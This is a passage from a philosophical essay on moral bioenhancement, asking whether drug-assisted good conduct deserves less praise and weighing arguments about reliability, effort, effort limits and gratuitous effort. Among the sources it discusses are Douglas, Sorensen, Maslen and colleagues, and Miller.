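If the trouble with the calming drug is that it makes a man less responsive to reasons, it might be better to improve how he responds to them. Schaefer (2015) proposes something similar in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, although he uses "direct" differently from Douglas. For Schaefer, a direct enhancement aims to give people particular beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer considers right. An indirect enhancement aims to make people better at finding the right ones for themselves. He suggests improving people's logic and their grasp of moral concepts, and reducing biases such as favouring evidence for what they already think.

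Schaefer thinks Harris's version of cognitive enhancement is too limited, because it would mainly correct people's factual beliefs. Better memory might help a witness work out whether Joan killed Anne, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether killing is always wrong.

This approach has an advantage when circumstances change. If an enhancer gives someone a fixed motive, that person acts well only as long as the enhancer chose correctly and the motive still suits the situation. A treatment that helped the violent man distinguish attackers from people who had merely annoyed him could improve his conduct toward both.

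Schaefer mainly objects to large programmes that would change many people's morals at once and leave a society with too little disagreement. But he would allow indirect enhancements that reduce akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement, and he thinks people should be free to alter their own inclinations directly for this purpose. James fits this case because he thinks he ought to be fair and wants help with it.

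One objection is that akrasia can be good, as when Huck Finn failed to turn Jim in. Schaefer replies that the story is striking because such cases are rare. People's considered judgements usually take more into account than their passing inclinations do, and an enhancement needs to lead to better conduct only with "relatively high frequency". That standard is sensible for deciding which treatments to allow, but it would be too easy to meet as a standard for praise, because the violent man now acts rightly 89 times out of 100.

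Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, develop the proposal by drawing on an early paper by John Rawls about what makes someone a competent judge of moral questions. They define moral reliability as how likely a person is to reach the right moral conclusions, and list six things that contribute to it: logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of the facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy, and freedom from bias. Direct emotional modulation might change two of these, empathy and bias, so the choice between improving people's emotions and improving their judgement is less sharp than it first appears. They also admit that someone could do well on all six and still be unreliable.

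Someone can also reach the right conclusion and fail to act on it. The violent man may see that he ought to drag the attacker away but be unable to summon enough aggression to do it. Schaefer acknowledges that nobody could fully verify that an indirect enhancement had worked. Researchers could test whether people reasoned more carefully, but to judge whether their conduct had morally improved, they would have to rely on their own moral views, which is what the indirect approach was meant to avoid.

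### Does praise require virtue?

Virtue ethicists require more than a record of good conduct. *Why Moral Bioenhancement Cannot Reliably Produce Virtue* (Lebkuecher, Hornewer and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtue as a stable character trait that combines good motives, practical wisdom and settled habits. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, includes the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Lebkuecher and colleagues argue that biomedical enhancements tend to be passive, so people who use them miss the experience and reflection through which virtue develops. They accept that enhancement may support that development, but deny that it is enough.

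This seems right about the violent man, whose problem is largely a lack of practical wisdom or of the ability to act on it. It is probably also right about James in his first week, if virtue takes years of practice. But people can deserve praise for what they do without having the corresponding virtue. A coward who stands up to a bully deserves a good deal of credit, even if he goes back to being a coward afterwards. Lebkuecher and colleagues give a reason not to call a newly enhanced person virtuous, but this doesn't settle whether he deserves praise for a particular act.

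Ordinary moral training is not very reliable either. According to Curzer (2023), becoming virtuous by habit takes much more luck than learning even quite complex skills. A person needs adequate resources and freedom from severe disease. She also needs a coach, perhaps a parent, friend, therapist or parole officer, who is perceptive enough to spot the problem and has the skill and time to deal with it. Aristotle thought that northern Europe was too cold for virtue to develop. If luck in becoming good reduced the praise people deserve for acting well, a woman whose parents raised her to be generous would deserve less praise too.

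### Which accidents matter?

The first step of the unreliability argument is that praise requires a reliable process, but so far nobody has said how reliable it has to be. One answer comes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who holds that a right act has moral worth only if the person wants to do what is right and knows that this act is right. Knowledge is supposed to rule out being right by accident. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock at exactly the time it shows has a true belief about the time, and good grounds for it, but doesn't know the time. Philosophers call situations like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier.

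Neil Sinhababu uses a Gettier case against Sliwa in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024). William has lent Ava a weapon and is pounding furiously on her door, demanding it back. She isn't sure whether she has to return it, so she texts her rabbi, who gives excellent moral advice. He replies "No", and she keeps the weapon. William then goes to Beth, who has another of his weapons, and she sends the rabbi the same message. But a thief has just stolen the rabbi's phone. The thief flips a coin and replies "No" because it comes up tails. Beth thinks the rabbi sent the answer, and she keeps the weapon too.

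Only Ava knows that she is doing the right thing, since Beth would have received the opposite advice if the coin had landed the other way. Yet Sinhababu thinks both refusals deserve the same praise, because the two women faced the same problem and handled it the same way, and the theft was too remote from them to affect what they deserve. He adds that Ava only narrowly avoided Beth's situation, since the thief could have taken the phone a few minutes earlier.

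Sliwa can praise Beth for seeking good advice and following it, but on her view Beth still deserves less credit than Ava for keeping the weapon, which is hard to accept. One could instead deny that either woman deserves much praise. Alison Hills argues that taking someone else's word on a moral question doesn't provide the understanding that praise requires. Sinhababu replies that Sliwa can't say this, because she accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony. Readers who agree with Hills may find the example less persuasive, but its main point doesn't depend on testimony.

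The same thing could happen with a drug. Suppose two biased judges buy it in good faith. One gets genuine tablets, and the other gets counterfeits from a factory that normally fills them with chalk but used the right ingredient that day by mistake. Both judges lose their bias and sentence fairly from then on because they care about the people in front of them. The second judge came very close to staying biased, but it is hard to see why her sentences deserve less praise than the first judge's.

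The violent man's unreliability is different, because it lies in how he responds to other people. Sinhababu says that what gives an act its worth is "too deeply inside us" for a stolen phone to affect it, but a calming drug does act inside us. Even so, the man's unreliability in situations that call for force doesn't determine what he deserves in others. A nurse may be very patient with frightened people but unable to be firm with the few who need it. We can wish she were firmer and still admire her patience, because she is patient for her patients' sake.

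Reliability is not enough for praise either. If an inspector checked every sale in town and closed any shop that overcharged, Kant's shopkeeper might charge the fair price every day for forty years, but he would deserve no more praise than before. One could object that he is still unreliable in the relevant sense, since he would start cheating if the inspector left. But he would cheat because he cares about profit and not about his customers, which already explains why he deserves no praise. Good conduct in varied circumstances is useful evidence of what someone cares about, but it doesn't seem to be a separate requirement for praise.

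So some of the violent man's 88 acts of restraint may deserve praise and others not. He is responding to a good reason if he lets an insult pass because he sees that the other man is drunk and harmless, but not if he lets it pass because nothing makes him angry any more. We may learn more about him from what he does when he ought to fight and can't. Suppose he sees a stranger under attack, finds that he has no aggression to draw on, and runs for help. He has failed to use force when he should have, but he plainly cares what happens to the stranger.

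## Does effort make a good act more praiseworthy?

When the violent man runs for help, he at least makes an effort. Keeping his temper used to be a struggle, but on the drug it takes no effort, so many people would think less of his good behaviour. Leon Kass, whom Douglas quotes in his article on desert, says that achievements due to drugs or implants look "cheap", because people ought to work hard for their achievements. Ronald Cole-Turner similarly sees "a glory and a dignity" in what people accomplish through struggle.

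Kass and Cole-Turner were writing about human achievement in general. Applied to moral conduct, as in *Douglas on Moral Enhancement and Superficiality (Part Three)*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The more effort goes into a good act, the more praise it deserves.
2. Good conduct takes less effort if a person reaches it through a moral enhancer than if he reaches it by deliberation.
3. So good conduct that comes from an enhancer deserves less praise.

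The effort in the first step could be the effort of becoming a better person or of doing the good act itself. James's colleague worked hard for years to become fair, by reading and arguing, but he may now find it easy to pass a fair sentence. Another judge might still be prejudiced and have to resist his prejudice in every trial. A drug could save someone either kind of effort.

The second step is not true of every enhancer. Anabolic steroids speed up an athlete's recovery, so he can train again sooner and may work harder than before. Douglas doesn't rely on this point, just as he doesn't rely on his similar reply about agency. It also doesn't obviously apply to James, whose drug spares him years of work on himself. So it matters more whether the first step is true.

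### David and Felix

Douglas supports the first step with two characters. David grew up in a loving family that encouraged moral sensitivity, in a society that did the same. He still has to think about what to do, but he finds it fairly easy to do the right thing. Felix's family encouraged violence, made bigoted remarks and treated moral sensitivity as weakness, and their society was little better. Felix overcame this and now behaves just as well as David.

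Most people would probably give Felix more credit, and the obvious explanation is that he had to work harder. Douglas gives a similar example from sport, in which two runners, Gibbs and Hamilton, train about equally hard and both finish a marathon in just under four hours. Gibbs is so gifted that this is easy for him, while Hamilton has the wrong build for distance running and needs an enormous effort to finish at all. Hamilton seems to deserve more credit in at least one respect.

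But people also admire those who do good without a struggle. We admire a saint partly because she lacks the selfish impulses that the rest of us have to fight. The same is true of ordinary decency. Suppose one babysitter has to suppress an urge to hit the children and another never feels it. Both treat the children well, and the first works much harder at it, but few parents would say the first deserves more praise. Aristotle seems to have been drawn to both views. He ranked the person whose desires are already good above the person who masters bad ones, yet he also wrote that virtue is always concerned with what is harder.

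Danaher concludes that effort isn't necessary for a high degree of praise. He adds that even if Felix deserves more praise than David, we would still like more people to be like David. That is surely right, but it concerns what sort of people it would be good to have, not how much praise David deserves.

*The paradoxical relationship between morality and moral worth* argues that it would not obviously be good if society made it easy for most people to be reasonably good. If praise depended entirely on effort, every improvement in how parents raise children would leave the next generation less praiseworthy. This result is odd, but we can accept it, just as we accept that better wiring gives firefighters fewer chances to be heroic.

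### Three donors

The philosopher Kelly Sorensen tried to explain why both ease and struggle can seem admirable. Douglas (2013), in *The Relationship Between Effort and Moral Worth*, sets out Sorensen's model and proposes changes to it. The model starts with three people who each give $100 to UNICEF. Janette feels no reluctance. Lori would quite like to spend the money on herself and needs considerable effort to write the cheque. Nigel has something close to a phobia of donating and manages it only after a severe struggle. Sorensen's intuition is that Janette and Nigel both deserve a great deal of praise and that Lori deserves less than either.

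This is puzzling if effort simply makes an act better or simply makes it worse. Sorensen's solution is to distinguish the effort a person exerts (effort expended) from the effort she needs to exert to do the act at all (effort required). Effort expended raises the worth of the act, while effort required lowers it because needing to try hard reflects a defect in the person's character. Nigel gets a lot of credit for trying and very little for his character, while for Janette it is the other way round. Lori gets only a moderate amount for each.

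Some invented formulas show how this could work. Let e be effort expended and r be effort required, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that

worth = e²/10 + (10 − r)²/10

The first term is the credit for trying and the second is the credit for not needing to. If each donor exerts just as much effort as she or he needs, e equals r, and the results are:

| Donor | Effort expended and required | Credit for trying | Credit for ease | Worth |
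|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janette | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lori | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Nigel | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The graph of worth is U-shaped because the formula squares its terms. If worth were simply e + (10 − r), each extra unit of effort would add as much credit as it took away, and all three donors would score 10. With squares, the tenth unit of effort expended adds 1.9 points and the first adds only 0.1, so a severe struggle earns far more than twice as much as a moderate one.

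On this model, the effort argument holds for some people but not others. Suppose that Andrew, the doctor with a racial aversion, forced himself to treat a non-white patient properly on a few good days before his treatment. If this took 9 units of effort, his worth on those days was 8.2. If magnetic stimulation reduces the effort to 1 unit, his worth is again 8.2. But a weaker treatment that reduced the effort only to 5 units would lower his worth to 5, because he would then be like Lori instead of Nigel.

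It is hard to believe that Andrew would deserve less praise after half a cure than after no cure or a complete one, since his commitment to his patients could be the same in all three cases. If it is, the problem may be that the model counts only the effort he exerts, not the effort he would have been willing to exert.

### What Andrew would have done

Douglas makes this point with two versions of Janette, both of whom donate without effort. The first would have donated even if she had been strongly tempted to keep the money, and the second would have given up as soon as donating became difficult. The first Janette's gift seems to deserve more praise, although both women exert and need the same amount of effort.

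They differ in what Douglas calls their effort limit. We can find a person's limit by imagining a series of situations like the actual one, except that in each, doing something at least as good takes slightly more effort than in the one before. Eventually she would not do it. Her limit is the most effort she would have exerted before that point.

Douglas is unsure how the limit affects worth. It might make a low level of actual effort count less heavily against someone, or it might earn credit of its own. He also raises, without accepting or rejecting it, the more radical possibility that actual effort matters only as evidence of the limit. Someone who exerts 9 units, for example, must have a limit of at least 9. This view would have the advantage that people wouldn't gain or lose credit because of how hard their circumstances happened to make things.

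If the radical version is right, the effort limit replaces e in the formula. If Andrew's limit is 9 throughout, his worth rises from 8.2 before any treatment to 10.6 after the weaker treatment and 16.2 after the stronger one. The half cure is no longer a problem. If his limit fell to 1 after the stronger treatment, his worth would return to 8.2. The result therefore depends on whether the treatment reduces his willingness to try, and there is no general reason why removing an obstacle should do that.

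The limit also helps to compare James with his colleague. If James would have spent years reading, arguing and examining his conscience had there been no drug, he was prepared to do as much for fairness as his colleague did. But if he took the drug because it was easy, and would otherwise have gone on as before, his colleague cared more, even if the drug and the sentences James passed were the same as in the first case.

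James's colleague has proved what he would do, and James has not. Dana Nelkin, quoted in Miller's *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, observes that a difficult good act lets us see how high a person's moral concern is, whereas an easy one doesn't distinguish between high and low concern. This may explain much of our preference for Felix, who has done right against fierce opposition when David has never had to. We can reasonably have more confidence in Felix, but if David's limit is just as high, we may be wrong to think he deserves less praise.

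Someone might object that the effort limit reflects a person's character and has too little to do with the particular act. Douglas replies that whether an act was right by accident also depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances. If those facts affect the act's worth, it is hard to see why facts about effort shouldn't.

His reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that praise requires reliability. They could instead appeal to Arpaly, because one of her signs of strong concern, how much it takes to stop someone from acting on it, is very close to the effort limit. But the limit isn't quite the same as the strength of the person's present desire. Douglas points out that Janette might have a very strong desire to donate that would vanish as soon as anything got in the way. A drug could also produce a desire like that, such as a surge of generosity that lasted only until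 the donor had to look for her bank card.

### Obstacles inside and outside moral character

A good act can take effort for reasons unrelated to a person's moral faults. Douglas imagines a society that discourages charity with complicated regulations. A donor there might have to work very hard to give $100 even if she had no wish to keep it. He also imagines a state that requires every donor to do some sums on a tax form, which is easy for most people but a struggle for anyone who is bad at arithmetic. Neither donor's struggle reflects a moral defect, so neither should lose credit for it.

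Douglas therefore proposes that effort required should lower worth only when the obstacle lies within the person's moral character, by which he means the parts of someone's character that are open to moral criticism. A weakness in arithmetic is in the donor's head, but it is outside her moral character in this sense. (He would also leave out effort that a person had no need to exert.)

The distinction makes Nigel harder to assess. Lee (2016), in *Effort and Ethics*, suggests that his phobia could be either part of his moral character or an illness. If it is part of his character, something is wrong with him, and Lee thinks we admire him only by the standards of a bad person trying to be less bad. If it is an illness, his donation is more like that of a busy person who finds an hour to help, and he deserves real admiration. On Lee's view there is no U, because needing to struggle against one's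 own character always counts against a person. Nigel seems to be an exception only because we may be thinking of him as ill.

That seems too harsh on people like Felix. Miller discusses someone who grew up in a racist family, has come to see his inherited attitudes as false and evil, and fights them whenever they surface. Miller argues that if this man isn't responsible for his attitudes, the effort of resisting them makes him more praiseworthy. He thinks effort can count in a person's favour even when they are partly to blame for the obstacle, as when an addict struggles to get clean. We can accept these judgements and still deduct some praise for bad character, treating Felix's leftover bigotry as a fault while admiring his fight against it.

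The distinction between obstacles has a surprising result for opponents of enhancement. If actual effort is what counts, the effort argument is much stronger against curing a fear of blood than against weakening a racial aversion. Suppose a surgeon is terrified of blood and needs 10 units of effort to begin each operation. Her terror is outside her moral character, so it doesn't reduce her credit for ease. With only this change, the original formula gives her 10 for ease and 10 for trying, a total of 20. If a pill cures her phobia, she no longer has to try, and her score falls to 10. Andrew's aversion, by contrast, is clearly a moral defect, and a treatment that took him from 9 units of effort to 1 left his score unchanged.

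But hardly anyone thinks a surgeon deserves half as much credit for saving lives once she gets over her fear of blood. If we count her effort limit instead, she scores 20 both before and after the pill, provided she would still operate if the fear came back. This is a good reason to prefer the limit to actual effort, at least where the two conflict.

### Effort as one cost among several

People sometimes admire effort because it is a sacrifice. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, argue that effort is only one kind of sacrifice, and that people who focus on it overlook the others. They compare two runners, Jacek and Maurice, who both dislike exercise and both finish a marathon in two hours and 58 minutes. Jacek forces himself to train. Before each session, Maurice takes a drug that makes training less unpleasant, so he trains more often and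 for longer.

Drugs with somewhat similar effects may already exist. Maslen and colleagues cite evidence that modafinil makes some tasks more enjoyable, and that amphetamine makes people more willing to put up with effort for a reward. One user of the stimulant Adderall said it doesn't necessarily make you smarter, but "on it, I don't mind doing work".

On their account, someone deserves praise for an achievement only if he pursued it voluntarily. Beyond that, the amount depends on how much the pursuit was likely to cost him, how strongly he was committed to it and how valuable the goal was. Maslen and colleagues suggest that these combine roughly as follows:

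praise = value × (cost + strength of commitment)

Multiplying by value explains why someone who devotes his life to counting blades of grass deserves little praise, however much he gives up for it. Value here is relative to the person's abilities, so that people with fewer talents aren't at a disadvantage.

Suppose the marathon has a value of 2. Jacek spends 6 units of effort and 3 of time, and the strength of his commitment is 5, so he scores 2 × (6 + 3 + 5) = 28. If Maurice differed only in spending 2 units of effort, he would score 2 × (2 + 3 + 5) = 20, and the usual suspicion of drugs would be correct. But Maurice also spends more time training, say 5 units, and accepts some risk of side effects, say 1. Taking the drug may also show that he is more determined to succeed, which could raise his commitment to 6. He then scores 2 × (2 + 5 + 1 + 6) = 28 as well. These numbers are invented,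 and different ones could put either man ahead.

Determination counts because people often show how much they care about a goal by making it easier to reach. A student who locks her phone in a drawer has less temptation to resist, but she deserves credit for planning ahead. Douglas's philanderer does much the same when he tells his friends that he has given up the bar. Maslen and colleagues contrast this with a coach who secretly puts a motivational drug in his team's breakfast. The players still choose to train, but taking the drug isn't evidence of their commitment because they didn't choose to take it.

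On this account, people also deserve credit for work they did long ago. Usain Bolt can smile at the cameras as he wins an Olympic final because he has trained for years. Another character, Berit, loves exercise and trains five days a week. Maslen and colleagues say she might deserve as much praise as Jacek for staying healthy, or more, if she gives up more time or taught herself to enjoy exercise. Similarly, if Felix now finds kindness easy, he could still deserve credit for the years it took him to get there.

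A person can also use the effort he saves for something else. Maslen and colleagues describe a scientist, John, who could put all his time and effort into one vaccine or use the same amount to develop three. He would deserve more praise overall for the three, although each would take less effort. If Andrew no longer puts effort into hiding his disgust, he may have some left for the patients he used to hurry out of the room.

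This account is sensible for marathons and vaccines, but it has a problem with moral conduct. Finding exercise unpleasant isn't a moral failing, so Jacek's struggle to train doesn't count against him. Being reluctant to treat people fairly usually is a failing. The babysitter who fights an urge to hit the children bears a burden that the other babysitter doesn't, and if burdens always count in a person's favour, she deserves more praise unless the other babysitter's commitment is stronger. Sorensen's model avoids this by deducting praise when the effort reflects a bad character. Maslen and colleagues could add a similar deduction, but then Andrew would lose less praise if his aversion were removed than Maurice loses when training is made pleasant.

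### The medic and his double

Miller argues that two people who care equally may not deserve equal praise. If so, effort and sacrifice don't matter only because they show how much a person cares. His main example is Desmond Doss, an American army medic who refused to touch a gun. During the Battle of Okinawa in 1945, Japanese fire drove Doss's fellow soldiers back down a 400-foot cliff. Doss stayed at the top with the wounded, dragged them to the edge one at a time and lowered them to safety. Over twelve hours he is thought to have saved 75 men.

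Miller then imagines a double who has all of Doss's attitudes but slips on the way up and breaks his leg. He would have done everything Doss did, but he spends the battle in his tent. According to attributionism, people are fundamentally responsible only for their attitudes, and their acts matter because they express those attitudes. This seems to imply that the injured man deserves as much praise as Doss, which Miller finds very hard to believe. He doesn't think the lives Doss saved can explain the whole difference, because we would still admire Doss more than his double if a hidden sniper had killed every man Doss lowered. He concludes that the best explanation is Doss's effort, his sacrifice or both.

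If this is right, effort limits alone can't determine how much praise someone deserves, since the injured man's limit is as high as Doss's. But the comparison is less damaging to enhancement than it looks, because Doss's double doesn't rescue anyone or even try to, whereas Andrew treats his patients. To find out whether effort itself matters, we need to compare two people who do the same good act with the same attitudes but different amounts of effort.

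Suppose a third medic reaches the top of the cliff and finds a working winch. He stays under fire for the same twelve hours and lowers the same 75 men, but with far less effort. I doubt anyone would give him a lesser medal.

If the winch also kept him out of range of enemy fire, people would probably admire him less, because he would no longer be risking his life. So the danger seems to matter more than the physical effort.

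Nelkin separates effort from sacrifice with the example of a soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save the people around her. She may not have to try hard, but she gives up her life. Miller counts a loss as a sacrifice only if the person acts for some goal and could foresee the loss as a possible outcome. A driver who dies in an unforeseeable crash while taking someone to hospital hasn't sacrificed himself in this sense.

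A drug that removes an inner struggle usually doesn't remove sacrifices like these. James may still lose his seat for being fair if voters in his district like harsh sentences, and Andrew still gives up his evening when he stays late with a patient.

Miller tentatively suggests that praise may be a kind of compensation for what a person has lost. He acknowledges the difficulty that Doss would then stop being praiseworthy once people had honoured him enough. The suggestion fits gratitude better than moral worth. In another of Miller's examples, two friends promise to help someone move house, and one of them falls ill that morning. Both were equally willing, but the one who spent the day carrying furniture is owed special thanks. If the thanks owed depend on how burdensome a good act was, Andrew's patients might owe him slightly less after his treatment than when every appointment was a struggle,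 though few patients would thank a doctor for overcoming his disgust at them.

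## Does effort count when an easier route was available?

Suppose James's colleague could have taken the drug himself all along. He knew that within a week, and without side effects, it would make him as fair as years of reading and arguing would, but he chose to read and argue. Douglas argues that the colleague's extra effort may then deserve no praise. Douglas calls effort gratuitous when there is no more reason to exert it than not to.

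### Making things hard on purpose

If effort always made good conduct more praiseworthy, people could earn more praise by creating obstacles for themselves. Douglas gives the example of David, who finds it fairly easy to do right. As Danaher retells it in *Douglas on Moral Enhancement and Superficiality (Part Three)*, David joins the Ku Klux Klan, absorbs as much of its bigotry as he can, and then laboriously rids himself of it. Afterwards he behaves just as well as before. Danaher thinks the detour adds nothing to the worth of David's conduct and might even reduce it.

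David's plan is wrong partly because he might have hurt someone or never recovered. But a safer version seems just as pointless. If he paid a hypnotist to make him reluctant to say thank you and then spent a year overcoming the reluctance, nobody would think more highly of his thanks.

Felix may have worked no harder than David did after leaving the Klan. But Felix didn't choose his bigoted family, and he would have remained a bigot without the effort. His effort was not gratuitous, so it can count in his favour.

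### A choice between two routes

The general argument is about two similar people who want to reach the same good conduct. Each could take a drug or a harder, deliberative route, and both know how much effort each route takes. One takes the drug and the other takes the harder route. Adapted from Douglas's article on desert, the argument then goes:

1. Either there is more reason to take the harder route than to take the drug, or there is not.
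2. If there is not, the extra effort is gratuitous, and gratuitous effort does not make anyone more deserving.
3. If there is, that reason already counts against taking the drug, whatever the drug does to desert.
4. So the appeal to effort either fails or depends on a separate objection to the drug.

(One sentence in the published article has "nongratuitous" where the argument requires "gratuitous".)

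To illustrate the third step, suppose the colleague's reading also taught him how to help younger judges notice their own biases, which the drug could not have done. That was a reason to choose the books. But an opponent who relies on it is objecting that the drug doesn't teach people to help others in this way, and that objection would be just as strong if the books had been easy.

Douglas finds a similar dependence in what he calls the argument from immoral means. People who succeed by doing wrong seem to deserve their success less. He imagines a figure skater who wins Olympic gold only because he assaulted and seriously injured a competitor, and a scientist who wins a Nobel Prize only because she ruthlessly exploited her junior staff. If taking an enhancement drug were always wrong in some way, people who succeeded with one might deserve their success less for the same reason. But an opponent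 would first have to show that taking the drug was wrong, perhaps because it alienates people from their true selves or undermines social solidarity, and the point about desert could only add to that objection.

Obtaining a drug wrongly also probably doesn't make the good conduct that follows less praiseworthy. If James stole his tablets from a hospital, he deserves blame for the theft, especially if a patient went without. But the theft is no obvious reason to think less of a fair sentence he passes a month later out of concern for the defendant. Ewart's case is different because the skater he injured might have beaten him.

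An opponent could reply that there is always a reason to take the harder route, since it makes a person more deserving. But whether it does is the point in dispute. If effort earns credit only when there is a reason to make it, the prospect of earning credit can't be that reason.

So a lot depends on whether needless effort really deserves no extra praise. Douglas says it would be "at the very least puzzling" if doing things the hard way for no reason made people more deserving, and he tries to explain away the cases that suggest otherwise, but he doesn't offer a proof.

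### Janette's marathon

One of these cases, from Douglas's article on effort, is about Janette, the donor who feels no reluctance. She could post UNICEF a cheque or give online, but she enters a marathon instead. The organisers pass on the $100 entry fee for every runner who finishes, and Janette finishes only with great effort. She knows that running makes her donation no better than a cheque would have been.

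In the invented formula for Sorensen's model, e²/10 + (10 − r)²/10, e is the effort a person expends and r is the effort she requires. Janette now expends 10 units and requires none, so she scores 10 + 10 = 20, the highest possible score. Nigel, with his phobia, scores only 10. Lori could raise her score from 5 to 12.5 just by struggling twice as hard as she has to.

Douglas suspects that Sorensen himself would not accept this. He proposes to count only necessary effort, which is the effort a person expends minus any part of it that was unnecessary. Janette's credit for trying then disappears:

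| Donor | Effort expended | Effort required | Worth, counting all effort | Worth, counting only necessary effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janette, online | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Janette, marathon | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Nigel | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Lori's extra struggle no longer helps her either, so she goes back to 5.

Douglas first defines unnecessary effort as effort that makes no difference to whether the person does that kind of good act. He then narrows the definition, because effort can make an act better without changing what kind of act it is. Someone who has hurt a friend could apologise with a printed card or a letter that takes an evening to write, and the time spent may matter to the friend. Effort can also seem sensible at the time but turn out to be useless. A donor might fill in a long form because the charity has wrongly told her that it will double her gift. On the final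 definition, effort is unnecessary only if it doesn't affect how morally desirable the act is and the person doesn't reasonably believe that it will.

Some people may still think the marathon makes Janette's gift a little worthier. Douglas suggests that they admire her as they would anyone who finished a marathon, which is not moral praise. This seems right. If Janette ran an ordinary marathon in the morning and gave $100 online in the afternoon, she would have run as far and given as much, but it would be odd to say that the running made her gift more generous.

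### Unnecessary or gratuitous?

Effort can be unnecessary without being gratuitous. It is unnecessary if it makes no moral difference to the act and the person has no good grounds for thinking it will. It is gratuitous if the balance of reasons, including non-moral ones, does not favour making it.

Suppose Janette's doctor has told her to take up running. She then has a good reason to enter the marathon, so her effort isn't gratuitous. But it is still unnecessary, because it does nothing for the children UNICEF helps. Looking after her own heart doesn't seem to make her gift more praiseworthy, so "unnecessary" is a better test here than "gratuitous".

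Now suppose there is no doctor, but the organisers add one dollar to the donation of everyone who finishes. Running now makes Janette's gift very slightly better, so the running is no longer unnecessary and her score returns to 20. Finding it hard to run is not a moral defect, so r stays at 0. But months of training to add a dollar are surely gratuitous, since she could have given UNICEF much more by doing a few hours of paid work instead. "Gratuitous" therefore gives the better answer in this case.

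One way to get both cases right is to consider only moral reasons, so that effort adds moral worth only if it was morally better to make it, or the person reasonably thought so. This also helps with heroic acts, such as that of a fisherman who has pulled nine people from the sea and goes back for a tenth as the weather gets worse. His own life may matter as much as the tenth person's, so he may have no more reason overall to go back than to stay in harbour. If we count every kind of reason, his effort is then gratuitous, but he plainly deserves great praise for going. Douglas could point out that his argument is about different routes to the same achievement, and that the fisherman has no easier way to save the tenth person. Still, if the danger to the fisherman doesn't cancel the praise he deserves, we should leave it out when we ask whether his effort counts.

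The restriction to moral reasons also affects the third step of the general argument. If James's colleague chose the books because he loves reading, he had more reason to choose them than the drug. But his love of reading is hardly an objection to the drug, and acting on it earns him no moral credit. An opponent of enhancement needs to give a moral reason for choosing the harder route.

### Kerr's faulty software

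Douglas imagines that Kerr and Lester independently make the same scientific discovery using the same statistical software. Kerr wants an extra challenge, so she has a colleague put bugs in her copy for her to overcome. The bugs drain her energy, as she could have predicted, so she misses some smaller insights. Douglas adds this detail so that her losses outweigh any benefit to her character. He doesn't think Kerr deserves more praise than Lester, but he grants that some people will.

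Many people seem to think this way. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* reports a replication in Germany and Mexico of an earlier finding that people who put more effort into a task seem more moral to others, even when the effort doesn't improve the result. But most of the research concerns paid work, as *See me, judge me, pay me* points out, and people may judge moral temptation differently. According to Berman and Small, in *Discipline and Desire*, people credit someone who skips dessert for her willpower, but they credit a faithful spouse for not feeling tempted. So even if Kerr's struggle impresses us, a judge's struggle against prejudice might not.

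Douglas thinks we can explain the intuition about Kerr without giving gratuitous effort any worth. Her struggle is evidence that she would have persevered if faulty software had been her only option and the effort had been necessary. She seems to deserve more praise because she seems to have a high effort limit. He explains Janette's marathon in the same way.

We can test this explanation by supposing we already know Lester's limit. Perhaps he made an earlier discovery on a computer that crashed every hour and never considered giving up. If we know he would have dealt with Kerr's bugs just as patiently, it is hard to see why she deserves more praise for having asked for them.

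However, self-imposed effort is weaker evidence of a high limit than necessary effort. If someone exerts 10 units of effort because a goal requires it, she was willing to exert that much for that goal. Kerr worked hard partly for the challenge, so she might love hunting for bugs but abandon a discovery that required six months of copying out figures. Similarly, Janette may have wanted to run a marathon anyway, so we can't tell how hard she would have worked for UNICEF alone.

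Needless moral struggle can even be a sign that someone cares too little. A judge with James's bias might have the tablets but not take them, because she is proud of overcoming her prejudice by effort in every trial. If she fails in one trial out of 50, a defendant gets an unfair sentence for the sake of the judge's pride.

John, the scientist in Maslen and colleagues' vaccine example, might find a treatment for a deadly new virus. He could do all the calculations by hand, although he isn't sure he could manage the effort, or he could use a new tool that makes them much easier. Hundreds of people may die if he fails. Maslen and colleagues consider it reckless to work by hand, and they think he would deserve less praise for succeeding that way than for using the tool. In their formula, greater cost means greater praise, which by itself would seem to favour working by hand, so they add that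 people should not increase costs "recklessly or gratuitously". For a similar reason, they would give Maurice, the runner who takes a motivational drug, more praise for taking it than for relying on willpower that will probably fail him.

### Does the struggle do any good?

Effort that does not improve the act itself may still serve a purpose if it prepares a person for later acts. A student who learns to control her temper without a pill may be able to control it twenty years later, when she has small children and cannot get the pill.

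Douglas replies that even if effort generally builds character, this benefit won't always outweigh the drawbacks. Someone who takes the harder route to one goal tends to have less energy and willingness left for other goals. If James's colleague had taken the drug, he could have spent his evenings preparing for the next day's cases, and defendants would not have had to put up with his bias while he read.

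The training may well be worth the effort for the student. But then the objection to the pill is that it leaves her untrained. That objection would not apply to a pill that helped her learn self-control, however easily she learned it.

Struggle might also benefit society. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, the philosopher Lily Frank imagines a place where technology makes it easy to be good. People take a daily drug called Empathico, which helps them imagine each victim of a distant earthquake as an individual. When an office worker starts to write a gossipy email, sensors in her keyboard detect her stress, and the system releases a faint smell of apple pie. Frank asks whether people there would stop making moral progress, by which she means discovering new values or becoming sensitive to new sources of harm.

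She considers several ways struggle might contribute to progress. Guilt about cancelling plans with a friend may make someone think harder about friendship. Nurses who can't do what they know they should, because of hospital rules or a lack of time, sometimes become whistleblowers. Inner conflict may also lead people to new moral ideas, such as strategies of nonviolent resistance, and keep them from assuming they are already good enough.

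But the same distress can also numb nurses to ethical problems or drive them out of the profession. Frank concludes that moral progress doesn't require struggle. If an electronic prompt reminds a doctor to greet her patients warmly, she may have more attention for harder questions, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is competent to refuse life-saving treatment. And someone who behaves consistently well in one area may notice a similar area where she doesn't.

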